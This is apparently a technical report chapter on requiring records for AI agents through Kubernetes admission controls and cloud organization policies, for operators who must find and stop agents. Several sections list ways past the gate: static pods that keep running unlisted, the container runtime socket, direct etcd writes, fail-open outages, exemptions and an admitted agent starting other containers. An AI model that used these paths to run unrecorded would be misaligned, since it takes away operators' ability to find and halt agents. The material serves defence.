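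The other way is a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which the API server evaluates itself. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes its three parts. The policy contains a condition written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for such tests. A binding determines where the policy applies. An optional parameter object, stored in the cluster, supplies values for the condition, such as the maximum number of copies of a program. The condition can read the requested pod, its namespace, details of the request and the parameters, but it cannot call an outside service.

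| | Webhook | ValidatingAdmissionPolicy |
|---|---|---|
| What it can look up | Anything its server can reach, including a live register | The request, its namespace and parameter objects in the cluster |
| Speed | Typically milliseconds, with a default limit of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30 | No network call, and a limit on how much computation each condition may use |
| How it breaks | Its server is down, slow or unreachable | The condition has an error, exceeds its computation limit or lacks its parameters |

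The API server calls validating webhooks in parallel and mutating ones in sequence. If each webhook takes 20 milliseconds, three validating webhooks add about 20 milliseconds to a request, while three mutating ones add 60. This delay probably matters little for an agent that runs all day, but it could matter for one that starts hundreds of short-lived pods.

Red Hat's *Chapter 6. ValidatingAdmissionPolicy [admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1]* lists more ways a policy can break, such as referring to a kind of parameter that does not exist. Both mechanisms have a setting that controls whether the API server refuses or admits the pod when the check breaks, and the default is to refuse.

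A webhook that runs in the cluster it guards can also block its own recovery. If its last pod fails, the replacement needs approval from a server that is no longer running. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* advises operators to exclude the webhook's own namespace from the check, which leaves that namespace unchecked by the gate. The guide also describes two webhooks that check each other's pods, so neither can start if both fail. A policy inside the API server avoids this problem because it has no pods of its own.

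The same guide recommends CEL where possible and suggests webhooks for complex logic such as calls to external services. A registration rule could use either, depending on where the company keeps its register.

Both kinds of check are normally objects created through the API server, so they do not exist until the server is running. This leaves a gap between when the server starts accepting requests and when the rules take effect (Kubernetes, 2026). The gap can be significant when a company restores a cluster from a backup. Version 1.36 introduced an experimental feature that loads rules from files before the server accepts any request, and administrators cannot delete these rules through the API. The feature moved to beta in version 1.37 in August (Kubernetes, 2026).

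Loading policies from files improves the gate's coverage, but these policies cannot use parameter objects, so they can require a record number and check its format but cannot look it up in a list in the cluster. A webhook loaded from a file can do the lookup if its server has a fixed web address. A company could use both, with a policy from a file that always requires a number and a webhook that checks whether the number is genuine.

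### Gatekeeper and Kyverno

*KEP-3488*, the Kubernetes design proposal for CEL policies, left reusable rule libraries and audits of existing objects to other projects. Two widely used projects are OPA Gatekeeper and Kyverno. Both work mainly through webhooks, so an outage can affect them just as it can affect a webhook that a company writes itself.

Gatekeeper applies Open Policy Agent, a general engine for evaluating rules, to Kubernetes. Each rule has a template and a constraint. The template holds the logic, such as "these labels must be present", and the constraint specifies which labels and which objects. A label is a short name and value attached to an object. A company could reuse one template to require record numbers on production pods and cost codes on everything else.

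Kyverno's rules can check, change or create objects, and can look up other objects in the cluster. Alauda's *Dynamically Inject PSA Security Contexts for Workloads* gives an example of a rule that fetches a namespace's settings whenever a new workload arrives there. A similar rule could fetch an agent's record if the company stored its records as objects in the cluster. Anyone writing such a rule now should probably use CEL, because younsl's *native admission policy* reports that Kyverno will remove its older policy language in version 1.20.

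Admission control checks requests, so a new rule doesn't affect pods that already exist. Gatekeeper can audit stored objects against its rules, and Kyverno can scan them in the background. Either could list the unrecorded pods, which a company could then register and restart to establish the baseline. Neither can find a container that has no object in the API server.

### Refusing an agent pod with no record

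Suppose each record in the register has a number, and every agent pod has to carry that number in a label named `agent-record`. Kyverno's *Admission Controllers 101* gives this kind of label check as a typical use of admission control. In CEL, the condition takes one line:

```
has(object.metadata.labels) && 'agent-record' in object.metadata.labels
```

The API server now refuses any pod without the label. This catches a developer who forgot to register an agent, but one in a hurry can write `agent-record: none` and the pod will start, because the condition tests only whether the label exists.

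To check the number itself, the company can copy the register's numbers into a parameter object and use a second condition:

```
object.metadata.labels['agent-record'] in params.data
```

A pod labelled 0417 now starts only if 0417 is in the copy, which may be out of date. If a program refreshes the copy every five minutes, a developer may have to wait that long to start a newly registered agent, which is a nuisance. An agent can also still start up to five minutes after its record is withdrawn, which breaks the timing condition.

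Storing each record as its own parameter object would make the gate refuse every agent once the cluster held more than one record. A policy can select many parameter objects at once, but a pod must then satisfy the condition for every one of them, and no pod could match both record number 0417 and record number 0418.

Each agent can have a separate record, stored as a parameter object, if it has its own namespace. When the binding does not name a namespace for the object, the API server looks for it in the requested pod's namespace. The company can set the binding to refuse the pod if the object is missing, so an agent's pods can start only after its record is created. Only the registration service should have permission to create these objects, since a developer who could create one could approve their own agent.

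A webhook can query the live register for each new pod, which removes the need for a copy. But the cluster then depends on the register being available, and in a company with 30 clusters, one database failure could block new pods in all of them. Caching answers would reduce this dependence but bring back the delay before changes to the register take effect. The documentation for ImagePolicyWebhook, an optional Kubernetes controller that consults an outside server about container images, shows a configuration that reuses an approval for 50 seconds. Saltzer and Schroeder's doubts about stored permissions apply during those 50 seconds.

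A pod can also carry a genuine number that belongs to another agent. If record 0417 belongs to the invoice agent, a sales analyst could copy that number onto an unregistered agent, which would then pass either kind of lookup. To satisfy the binding condition, the gate has to check at least the pod's container image and the account it runs under against the record. The check should use the image's hash, since a name such as "latest" can refer to different software next week. A signature on the image could add evidence of who built it.

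The rule also has to cover changes to existing pods. Otherwise someone could start a pod with one agent's number on its label and later change it to another's, and an operator looking for the second agent would stop the wrong one. Kubernetes treats some changes to a pod, such as adding a temporary container for debugging, as requests to a subresource. A rule that lists only pods does not match these requests, so the company also has to list the relevant subresources.

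Deciding which pods are agents is harder than any of these checks. If the rule applies only to pods with the label `type: agent`, a developer can avoid it by leaving the label out. For this reason, the Kubernetes documentation advises selecting objects by label only for opt-in webhooks. A safer rule requires a record for every pod in any namespace where someone could run an agent, including pods for ordinary web servers and databases. This makes the register longer, but nobody has to work out whether a container holds an agent.

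### Pods that controllers create

Developers usually request pods indirectly, by creating an object such as a Deployment, which keeps a chosen number of identical pods running, or a Job, which runs pods until a task is complete. Each object contains a pod template, and a Kubernetes program called a controller uses it to request the pods.

If the gate checks only Deployments, an unrecorded agent can start from a Job or from a pod created directly. Adding Jobs to the rule would still miss agents started by an extension with its own kind of controller. A check on pods covers all of these cases, because every controller has to create its pods through the API server.

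But a check on pods alone can confuse developers. The API server accepts the Deployment and the developer sees a success message, but no pods appear, because the refusal goes to the controller that requested them. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* describes a built-in security check that warns the developer if a Deployment's template breaks a rule, but refuses only the resulting pods. Giant Swarm, a company that manages Kubernetes clusters, installs policies that refuse both the Deployment and its pods. Either approach can work for registration as long as the gate always checks the pods. The record number must be in the template, because a label on the Deployment does not pass to its pods.

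Checking the Deployment also allows the gate to compare the requester with the owner in the record. The Deployment request usually comes from the developer's account or a deployment tool, but the pod requests come from the controller's account, so the gate can't make this comparison when it checks the pods.

The record should also identify the Deployment as the object to stop. Suppose record 0417 covers a Deployment with 50 pods. If an operator deletes all 50, the controller requests 50 more, and the gate admits them because their record is still valid. To stop the agents, the operator has to delete the Deployment or set its number of pods to zero.

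An idle agent may have no pods. In version 1.37, a Kubernetes autoscaler can reduce an idle workload to zero pods and create new ones when work arrives. An operator who lists only running pods during an emergency would miss this agent, and it could start again with the next customer email. The autoscaler marks the workloads it has reduced to zero, which helps operators tell them apart from those a person has stopped.

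Upgrading Kubernetes can also stop a rule from matching some workloads. Kubernetes sometimes offers the same kind of object through several API versions, and by default a webhook rule written for one version also matches the equivalent ones. But when Kubernetes removed an old version of Deployments, rules written only for that version stopped matching Deployments created through its replacement. A company should therefore repeat its test with a harmless, unrecorded workload after every upgrade. It can send the request as a dry run, in which the API server performs the admission checks without saving the pod.

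### Paths that skip admission

The Kubernetes project lists ways to change a cluster without passing the API server's controls. Each involves either a node or the database, and all require access that an ordinary developer should not have.

| Path | What can run without a check | Does it appear in the API server's list of pods? | Official mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static pods | Pods that the kubelet starts from files or a web address | Usually | Turn the feature off where a node does not need it, restrict who can change the files and the kubelet's settings, and audit access |
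| The kubelet's own interface | Commands inside containers on that node | Only the existing pod appears | Require authentication, limit permissions on nodes, and restrict the network port to trusted addresses |
| Direct writes to etcd | New workloads, written straight into the database | Yes | Protect the keys, use a separate certificate authority for etcd, and restrict its network port |
| The container runtime socket | Containers started on the node without the kubelet | No | Restrict access to the socket, preferably to the root user, and keep pods from mounting it |

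An operator can compare the cluster's list of pods with the register to detect a pod that someone wrote directly to etcd. This won't reveal a container started through the runtime socket, the connection the kubelet uses to start containers. Someone has to look on the node to find it.

Kubernetes does not record direct use of etcd or the kubelet's interface in its audit log, so the log cannot show whether anyone has used these paths. Permissions can also be broader than they appear. One that seems only to allow reading from nodes can let its holder run commands in any container on those nodes, and a company's certificate for checking etcd's health may allow changes to the whole database.

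An admitted agent may be able to reach these paths too. If its pod can write to the node's files, the agent may be able to start another container without passing through the gate. Admission control can reduce this risk by refusing pods that mount the container runtime's socket or sensitive directories on the node. A valid record should not exempt an agent from this rule, because the record covers only that agent and the access could let the agent start others.

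### The static pod that fails admission and still runs

Static pods exist because the API server often runs in a pod itself and cannot approve its own start. Kubernetes' *Static Pods* (2026) explains that kubeadm, a common tool for setting up clusters, has the kubelet start the API server, the scheduler and etcd from files on the node. The kubelet then sends the API server a request to create a mirror pod, an object that represents the static pod in the cluster's list.

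According to the Kubernetes documentation, if an admission rule refuses a static pod's mirror pod, the kubelet does not register the static pod with the API server but still runs it on the node.

Before the company installs its gate, an unrecorded agent in a static pod appears in the cluster's list, where a search could find it. Once the gate requires a record number, the API server refuses the agent's mirror pod, so the agent disappears from the list but keeps running. The refusal condition has failed, and the list that the rule was meant to make complete now omits a running agent.

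This can happen without an attacker. In *CKS*, on a training forum, djvassil reported that the API server's pod vanished from the list of pods after they turned on an older Kubernetes security policy. The API server still answered every query, including the one that produced the list. A log message showed that the policy had refused the mirror pod. In *Static pod problem*, a thread on the Kubernetes forum, another user's static pod had no mirror until the user removed a setting for image credentials from the pod's file. These are only two reports, from older versions of Kubernetes, but they show that routine configuration changes can hide a running pod.

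The surest remedy is to have no static pods on nodes where agents could run. STIG Viewer's *The Kubernetes kubelet staticPodPath must not enable static pods* (2026) reproduces a security rule for US defence systems that prohibits static pods and rates a violation as high severity. The rule is easier to follow on nodes that run ordinary workloads than on those that run the API server, where kubeadm depends on static pods. On API server nodes, a company can register the few static pods that belong there and restrict who may change the static pod files. The kubelet copies a static pod's labels to its mirror pod, so a record number included as a label in the file lets the mirror pod pass the gate.

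For any other static pod, it may be better to admit the mirror and raise an alarm, because refusing the mirror doesn't stop the pod and removes useful evidence. The exception has to be narrow, because a rule that trusts only the annotation identifying mirror pods might also admit ordinary pods. The Kubernetes project suggests allowing static pods only in specific namespaces. The rule can also require the request to come from a kubelet's account, whose name identifies the node an operator should inspect.

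Some static pods never get a mirror because their files contain settings that the API server cannot accept, so the company also needs to compare the containers on each node with the cluster's list. To stop an unrecorded static pod, the operator has to remove its file from the node or from the web address that supplies it. If the operator only deletes the mirror, the kubelet leaves the pod running and creates the mirror again.

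## Gates that fail open, exempt workloads or can be overridden

The refusal condition requires the gate to refuse to start any agent that has no record. Even a short outage can break this condition if the gate lets requests through while it is down. Operators also exempt some workloads from the check, keep a way to bypass it in emergencies, and let a few people delete it.

### What happens when the check breaks

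When a call to a webhook times out or fails with an error, the API server follows a setting called `failurePolicy`. `Fail` rejects the request, so the gate fails closed, while `Ignore` skips that check, so the gate fails open. The setting applies only to these failures, so a pod that a working webhook rejects doesn't start under either value.

Kubernetes treats a webhook that responds too slowly as one that has failed. Gatekeeper's installation settings, which Chainguard's *gatekeeper* reproduces, allow three seconds instead of Kubernetes' default of ten and use `Ignore`, which lets requests through when the webhook fails. If a company gave its registration webhook the same settings and the register took four seconds to respond, unrecorded agents could start even though nothing had crashed.

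A webhook set to fail open can still block work if its time limit is too long. Open Policy Agent's *Customizing Admission Behavior* warns that if the webhook's limit is longer than the limit on the whole request, the request fails before the failure policy applies.

Kubernetes uses `Fail` by default, but the tools installed on it differ. Gatekeeper uses `Ignore` for its rules because its developers cannot know how reliably a particular cluster will run the webhook. Kyverno's webhooks fail closed, which its documentation still listed as the default in 2025. For version 2.14 of KEDA, an add-on that scales workloads, *Admission Webhooks* lists `Ignore` as the default. An operator therefore has to check the setting in each cluster.

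### The Jetstack outage

Egan's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* describes an incident at Jetstack, a company that sets up Kubernetes for customers. Its engineers were upgrading a development cluster on Google Kubernetes Engine, Google's hosted Kubernetes service. They had upgraded another cluster the same way earlier that day without trouble.

1. Google's service upgraded the first of the machines that run the API server, and this machine began to handle all requests.
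2. The API server on the second machine tried to update a settings object in `kube-system`, the namespace that holds the cluster's own components. An Open Policy Agent webhook had to check the update, but its server did not respond and the update timed out.
3. The API server could not pass its health check without the update. It crashed and restarted repeatedly, and the upgrade stopped.
4. Requests to the API now failed intermittently, so nodes could not report that they were healthy. Google's automatic repair, which can treat a node as unhealthy after about ten minutes without a report, began to destroy and recreate all the nodes in an endless loop. Every team on the cluster lost service.

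Google's support staff helped trace the cause. The engineers could still sometimes reach the API, and they restored service by deleting the webhook's configuration.

Egan does not say what the webhook's failure policy was. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise based on the outage, sets it to `Fail`. The exercise also starts with the node repairs, which came last in Egan's account. `Fail` is plausible, because under `Ignore` an update would normally go ahead if its check timed out, but a time limit that was too long could have had the same effect as `Fail`.

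### Remedies for the circular dependency

The API server could not finish starting without the webhook, but the webhook ran on the cluster that the API server managed. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* gives a more extreme example, in which someone deletes every node in a cluster and Gatekeeper's servers disappear with them. Adding a node requires Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper cannot run until there is a node.

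The loop can also form while the webhook is still responding. zwindler (2026) reports in *kyverno killed my api server. again* that an API server restarted after an upgrade and tried to create its default range of network addresses. Kyverno rejected the request because its own connection to the API server had failed.

One remedy is to run several copies of the webhook in case one crashes, but copies on the same machine, rack or power supply can all fail together. According to Open Policy Agent, a changed rule may also take longer to reach all the copies when there are more of them. If a company changes a rule to withdraw an agent's permission, the agent could still start through a copy that has the old rule. Extra copies also don't prevent congestion. SysEleven, which runs Kubernetes for customers, has seen failing webhook calls clog the API server until unrelated requests timed out, including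 attempts to fix the problem.

Another remedy is to send the webhook fewer requests. After the outage, Jetstack limited its webhook to the two kinds of object that its policy checked, and to the namespaces that development teams could use. A registration gate can skip settings objects and new nodes without weakening the register, because neither is an agent, and skipping them would have exempted the update that blocked Jetstack's API server. Leaving out a namespace, however, would let agents run there without a record.

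Even a gate limited to pods usually has to exempt the webhook's own namespace, and Kyverno's *Troubleshooting* links blocked API servers mainly to clusters where someone has removed that exemption. With the exemption in place, the company has to control who can create pods in that namespace. It could also run the webhook on separate machines outside the cluster, but the gate would then depend on the network between those machines and the cluster.

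If these measures fail, an administrator can delete the webhook's configuration. This normally works even when the webhook is down, because Kubernetes does not call webhooks for changes to webhook configurations. A deployment tool may soon undo the deletion by restoring the configuration. While the configuration is missing, any agent can start, so the operator must afterwards check every pod created in that period against the register.

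### Which error costs more

Suppose a gate breaks for an hour in which 200 agents try to start, two of them without records. Failing closed delays 198 legitimate agents, while failing open lets two unrecorded agents in. If u is the share of starts without a record, failing closed costs less when

u × (cost of an unrecorded agent) > (1 − u) × (cost of a delayed start).

Here u is 0.01, so failing closed does less harm than failing open if one unrecorded agent does more harm than 99 delayed starts. That may be true of an agent that can move money, but it is less likely if the delayed starts include a hospital's appointment system.

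The best argument for failing open is that a broken check should not stop a whole company's work when someone can find the violations later. *Fail Open Mitigation*, by the policy software vendor Styra, recommends failing open for webhooks that apply to all resources, with monitoring to find any violations that got through. A gate that fails closed can block work for hours. At the UK's Ministry of Justice (2020), a webhook blocked every new ingress, a rule that routes outside traffic to a service, after a component it relied on failed to start. The ministry took 3 hours and 17 minutes to resolve the incident.

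But later monitoring can miss some of what the gate lets through. By default, Gatekeeper audits existing objects every 60 seconds, so a pod could start, send its emails and disappear between two audits. Deletions are even harder to audit because the deleted object is gone. If a company stores its records in the cluster and relies on the gate to stop anyone deleting the record of a running agent, a gate that fails open during such a deletion leaves the audit with no record to examine.

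The strongest argument for failing closed is that people notice the failure. Portal's *Fail-closed semantics*, a design note for a small Kubernetes project, calls a gate that fails open "silently absent" and argues that a blocked deployment alerts the operator within minutes instead of months. The formula also assumes that unrecorded agents are no more common during an outage than at other times. But an attacker who can overload a gate that fails open can choose when to start an unrecorded agent, which makes u much larger.

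If an operator will rely on the register in an emergency, failing closed is the better choice wherever agents can run. Existing pods keep running while the gate is down, which limits the harm, but the cluster can't replace any it loses. If the company can't accept this, it can use a policy set to `Fail` to require a record number and a webhook set to `Ignore` to look the number up. When the webhook breaks, a pod with an invented or withdrawn number can start, but one with no number still can't.

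Each time the gate fails open, it also undoes the baseline. The API server counts the requests it admits because a webhook failed, so an operator can set an alarm on that count. When the alarm goes off, the operator has to check the pods that started during the outage and anything those pods may have started elsewhere.

### Exemptions and why they accumulate

Some exemptions come from the companies that host clusters. Google warns that a badly configured webhook can stop its service from creating or changing resources in `kube-system`, and SysEleven requires customers to exclude that namespace from their webhooks. Other exemptions come with tools, such as Kyverno's exemption for its own namespace. Kubernetes also lets an administrator attach up to 64 conditions to each webhook, and a request that fails any one of them skips the check.

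Companies probably add exemptions more readily than they remove them. Suppose a payments team gets one on a Friday so that a release can go out. On Monday, nobody has a pressing reason to withdraw it. Withdrawing it might break something and the team would complain, while keeping it causes no visible problem until an unrecorded agent runs there. A cluster's critical dependencies are also hard to identify, according to Open Policy Agent. For example, some components use an ordinary settings object to decide which copy of a program is in charge. This difficulty gives administrators a reason to exempt too much.

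The ability to grant exemptions also needs protection. Gatekeeper can skip namespaces that carry a certain label, so anyone able to add the label could bypass every rule there. A second webhook therefore checks changes to these labels. It fails closed by default, but it handles only changes to namespaces, so an outage blocks little other work.

Google allows exceptions to Binary Authorization on Borg, its internal system for running jobs. According to Google's description, last updated in May 2024, services without access to sensitive data may use weaker rules or turn the check off, and a few other services may do the same with an approved exception. Google uses other controls for iterative work on machine-learning code, because human review before each deployment does not suit that work. An AI team might ask for a similar exception from registration, but its case would be weaker because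 filling in a record takes much less time than a code review.

Some exemptions don't affect the register because they cover only requests that don't start workloads. For example, from version 1.37, Kubernetes by default stops sending six kinds of login and permission checks to webhooks, because a faulty webhook could lock everyone out of the cluster.

A company can still require records for exempt workloads. The gate lets them start, and a separate program compares the pods in the exempt namespace with the register every few minutes. Each exemption can have its own entry in the register, with an owner, a reason and an end date. The gate resumes checking the namespace on that date unless someone renews the exemption. An administrator should register the pods already there before then, or the cluster may be unable to replace them.

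### Break-glass overrides

An exemption stands until someone removes it, whereas a break-glass override is for a single emergency. On Borg, a developer can set an emergency flag to run unreviewed code, but must give a justification. Binary Authorization then logs the job's details, the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the account the job runs under.

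At least once a day, a separate process checks jobs that have already started, including those developers deployed with the flag, against the current rules. It notifies the service's owners of any that break the rules, but the notice doesn't stop the job. The flag also works if Binary Authorization itself fails, so developers can still deploy a fix for it.

Google Kubernetes Engine has an equivalent for customers, a pod annotation that overrides Binary Authorization. An annotation is a note attached to an object, and whoever writes the pod's description can include one. The customer therefore needs to restrict who may use this annotation and watch for pods that carry it.

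The Kubernetes documentation also shows how to tie the override to a person's permissions. The administrator defines a permission called `breakglass` and configures the API server to skip the webhook for anyone who holds it. This makes it clear who can use the override, but the override applies to every matching request that person makes, including routine ones, and nobody has to give a reason. The company could grant the permission for an hour at a time and then withdraw it.

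This method can also fail in the emergency it is meant for. If an engineer with permission to skip the webhook creates a Deployment, that request skips it, but the gate refuses the resulting pods because the controller that creates them uses an account without the permission. The engineer has to create the pod directly, and the team should learn this in a drill before an emergency.

### What an override has to record

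An override can skip an agent's approval without skipping its registration. If the emergency procedure writes a record before the agent starts, every running agent still has a record, even though nobody has reviewed the new agent. If the procedure logs the agent an hour after it starts, the agent runs without a record for that hour.

| Entry | Use in a shutdown or review |
|---|---|
| The workload and where it runs | Lets the operator find the agent |
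| How to stop it, including anything that would restart it | Prevents the agent from returning after someone deletes its pod |
| Its owner, and the person who used the override | Gives the operator two people to call |
| A snapshot or hash of its code and instructions | Shows what started, even if someone edits the files later |
| The reason and the time | Lets a reviewer judge whether the emergency was real |
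| A deadline for full registration | Keeps a temporary agent from becoming permanent |

Suppose an invoice agent fails at three in the morning and an engineer starts an older version that the register no longer lists. A short form could collect most of the details needed for the record in a minute or two. The deadline for fully registering the agent might be noon. If nobody has done so by then, the procedure should stop the agent before closing the record.

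The register may be down during the emergency. The procedure then needs another place for entries, such as a log on a separate system, and an operator who wants to stop every agent has to read both the register and the log. Someone should copy the emergency entries into the register once it is working again.

### Who can remove the gate

Jetstack's engineers could fix their cluster because they had permission to delete the webhook. Anyone with that permission can delete a working registration gate. The Kubernetes design document *KEP-5793* calls this the self-protection gap. The checks cannot guard their own configuration, because a faulty rule could then block its own repair.

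The document's remedy is manifest-based admission control, the beta feature that loads rules from files before the API server accepts any request. According to Kubernetes, these rules keep working if the cluster's database fails. Kubernetes contributors first proposed the idea for webhooks in April 2020. They planned to turn the feature on by default in beta, but it does nothing until an administrator supplies the files.

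A rule in a file can also protect rules that exist only in the API. In an example from Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, such a rule makes the API server reject requests to change or delete any admission rule with a certain label. If a company put this label on its registration webhook, even a cluster administrator could not remove the webhook through the API.

Besides being unable to look up records in the cluster, the files can differ between API servers, because each server reads its own and Kubernetes does not synchronize them. If a company runs three API servers and one lacks the registration rule, about a third of new pods might go unchecked, assuming requests are spread evenly. Each server publishes a hash of its files, so an operator can detect the difference. A server refuses to start if a file is invalid, but if someone introduces an error later, it keeps the last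 valid version and logs the problem. An operator may therefore believe that a new rule is in force when it isn't.

People who use the API cannot list these rules either, so an auditor has to inspect the files. Whoever can edit the files can now remove the gate, including anyone who controls the tool that distributes them. The company could require two of these people to approve each change.

In an outage like Jetstack's, the API server would reject a request to delete a protected webhook, so an engineer would first have to change the file on each API server. The on-call team therefore needs a way to reach those machines that doesn't depend on the cluster.

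## Cloud organization rules that require metadata

A gate in a Kubernetes cluster has no effect on virtual machines or functions that a developer creates directly in the company's cloud account. For these, the company can set a rule across all its accounts that makes the cloud provider refuse any request to create a machine without a particular tag. A tag is a name and value attached to a resource, much like a Kubernetes label. The provider runs the check itself, so the company does not have to maintain a webhook.

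### How one rule reaches every account

Large companies often have a separate cloud account for each team or project. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a company can join its accounts into an organization, a tree with a root at the top and organizational units (groups of accounts) below it. A management account administers the organization.

An administrator can attach a service control policy (SCP) to an organization's root, an organizational unit or a single account. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that an SCP never grants permissions and only limits which ones people and programs can use. A developer can start a virtual machine only if their own permissions and the SCPs at every level above them allow it. If an SCP at the root denies an action, even an administrator with full rights in an account below can't perform it.

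Microsoft Azure has management groups that contain subscriptions, which contain resource groups. Google Cloud has an organization that contains folders and projects. Both let a company set a rule at one level that applies to everything below it.

| | AWS service control policy | Azure Policy with the deny effect | Google Cloud organization policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The request and who is making it | The resource's properties, whoever makes the request | The resource's properties, including its tags |
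| Whether a lower level can relax it | No | No, but an administrator can exclude part of the tree | Yes, if someone with permission replaces the inherited policy |
| Effect on existing resources | None until someone makes a request that the rule covers | Marks them as non-compliant | Usually none until someone updates them |

According to Microsoft, when a request breaks an Azure rule with the deny effect, Azure returns error 403 before the request reaches the service that would create the resource. A more permissive rule lower in the tree doesn't override a stricter rule above it, so an administrator has to exclude that part of the tree from the stricter rule. Microsoft allows up to 400 exclusions for each assigned rule and 1,000 exemptions at each level, so anyone checking the gate's coverage needs both lists.

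Google Cloud gives lower levels more freedom. Its *Scope organization policies with tags* describes an option to replace an inherited policy, for example on a single project. A company that wants a registration rule to hold everywhere should not give the teams that run agents permission to set policies.

### An AWS rule, line by line

The following SCP blocks requests to create a virtual machine unless they include a tag named `agent-record`. It is based on a rule in AWS's *Example SCPs for tagging resources*.

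```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "DenyMachineWithoutRecord",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
    "Condition": {
      "Null": { "aws:RequestTag/agent-record": "true" }
    }
  }]
}
```

`Version` is the date of the policy language, so it stays the same when the company edits the rule. `Statement` contains the rule, `Sid` is a name for it, and `Effect` makes it a refusal. `Action` is the request that creates and starts virtual machines, which AWS calls instances. `Resource` limits the rule to instances, and its asterisks stand for any region, account and instance. The original AWS rule requires the tag on the machine's disks too.

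`Condition` determines when AWS refuses a request. `aws:RequestTag/agent-record` refers to the value of that tag in the request, and `Null` tests whether it is missing. Here `true` means the tag is missing, so AWS refuses requests without it. If someone changed `true` to `false`, AWS would refuse every machine with a record number and start every machine without one.

Suppose the company also wants an `agent-owner` tag. Adding it to the same condition would weaken the rule, because AWS refuses a request only if every test in the condition is true. A request with an owner but no record number would then succeed. AWS therefore uses a separate statement for each required tag.

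Rules about tags often use four condition keys, which are the pieces of information a condition can test.

| Condition key | What it refers to | Use in a registration rule |
|---|---|---|
| `aws:RequestTag` | The value of a tag in the request | Require a record number at creation |
| `aws:TagKeys` | The names of all the tags in the request | Limit which tags people can add |
| `aws:ResourceTag` | The value of a tag already on the resource | Protect the record number afterwards |
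| `aws:PrincipalArn` | The person or program making the request | Let only one service create machines |

Since September 2025, AWS has also accepted conditions in SCP allow statements (AWS, 2025). A deny statement is still simpler for registration, because it overrides any permission granted elsewhere.

Creating a function is a different action and needs its own statement. The company should first check AWS's list of the condition keys that each action supports. Even then, the rule would cover only the function's creation, not its later runs, which could number in the thousands.

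A rule can also block a legitimate tool. AWS warns that a similar rule for secrets (stored passwords and keys) stops developers from creating them with CloudFormation, its tool for creating resources from a template. CloudFormation creates a secret and then tags it in a separate step, so the secret would briefly exist without a tag. The refusal is correct under the timing condition, but developers can't use a standard tool to create secrets, and the company may be tempted to exempt CloudFormation from the rule.

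### Why a required tag is not a verified record

Like the simplest Kubernetes label check, the example rule tests only whether the tag is present. Checking the format helps with typing errors but not much else. One AWS example requires an identifier of any five characters, so both "00417" and "zebra" would pass. A genuine identifier could also belong to another agent, or lead to a record whose owner left last year. *Tagging*, a guide on an AWS staff site, advises against treating tags as trusted input and recommends restricting who can set the important ones.

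An AWS tag policy can check a tag's value against a list. But AWS's *Enforce tagging consistency* warns that this check does not catch resources created without tags. A company would need an SCP to require the tag and a tag policy to check its value.

AWS's *Validate and enforce required tags in CloudFormation, Terraform and Pulumi* (2025) announced a newer check that detects missing tags in deployments made with these three tools, which create resources from files. A company can set the check to warn developers or block the deployment. The check doesn't cover machines that developers create by hand in the web console, so the company still needs the SCP.

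The list of valid numbers could also go in the SCP. In May, AWS (2026) doubled an SCP's maximum size to 10,240 characters and raised the limit on SCPs attached at each point in the tree from five to ten. A four-digit number with its quotation marks and comma takes seven characters, so one SCP could list about 1,400 records. But the list could go out of date like any copy of the register, and an SCP can't query the live register as a Kubernetes webhook can.

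Google Cloud comes closer to checking that a record exists. Google says an administrator must define a tag value before anyone can attach it, so a developer can't invent one. A company could allow only its registration service to define values for the `agent-record` tag, and have the service define one each time it writes a record. A rule that requires the tag would then accept only numbers that the service has issued.

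This arrangement also helps with two of the other conditions, binding and timing. Google Cloud's *Creating and managing tags* explains that a person needs permission on both the tag value and the machine to attach the value. The company can limit each team to its own numbers, so a sales analyst can't use one that belongs to the invoice team. This partly meets the binding condition, but it doesn't check the software on the machine. For timing, Google Cloud refuses to delete a tag value while a resource still has it. Somebody could detach the tag first, so the company also has to restrict permission to detach tags.

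The rule should use Google's test for tags attached directly to a resource. Machines inherit tags from their folder, so without this test one record number on a folder could satisfy the rule for 500 machines. Each tag can have at most 1,000 values, so a company with more agents than that would have to spread its record numbers over several tags.

Azure may eventually offer a more direct check. Microsoft (2025) lists settings that make a policy depend on a result from an external endpoint, a web address that Azure consults. If the token for that result is missing, the policy can refuse the request or only log it. Another setting limits how long a result stays valid. If a company could connect this to its own register, Azure could refuse machines that have no record in it. Microsoft's *az blueprint artifact policy* lists command options for acquiring a policy token and citing a change reference,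 which suggests Microsoft designed the feature mainly for approving changes.

### Letting one service create machines

On any of the three clouds, a company can stop developers from creating machines themselves and have a provisioning service do it for them.

1. A developer asks the service for a machine and supplies the details for the record.
2. The service checks them, including whether the named owner still works at the company, and writes the record.
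3. The service creates the machine with the record number as a tag.
4. It adds the machine's identifier to the record so that an operator can find and stop it.

The service writes the record before creating the machine, so a crash between the two steps leaves a record with no machine. The reverse order could leave an agent running without a record.

On AWS, an SCP can deny `ec2:RunInstances` to everyone except the service's role, an identity that a program can take on. AWS's examples use `aws:PrincipalArn` this way to exempt one administrator role from a rule against changing tags. Azure Policy doesn't check who makes a request, so on Azure the company has to use the separate permissions system to let only the service create machines.

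The service can also use the record to choose the machine's software, which makes it harder to register one agent and start another. But the rule does not apply to a second agent that someone installs on the machine later, as with commands inside a running container.

The provisioning service is exempt from the SCP, so Anderson's rule about exempt programs applies to it. Anyone who can use its role can create unrecorded machines, so the company should also deny changes to that role. If the service fails, nobody can create a machine without an emergency override.

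### Requests and resources the rules miss

SCPs do not affect the management account, so even a rule attached to the root does not cover agents that run there. A company with agents in that account should move them to an ordinary account and give very few people access to the management account.

SCPs also do not restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. A service that adds machines when demand rises may start them through such a role. The company therefore needs to put the record number in the template for those machines and regularly compare the running machines with the register.

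If an administrator disables the SCP policy type for the organization, AWS detaches every SCP at once. Enabling it again restores only a default policy that allows everything. The company has to reattach its own SCPs by hand, so it should keep a list of where each one belongs. It should also check every machine that started while they were detached.

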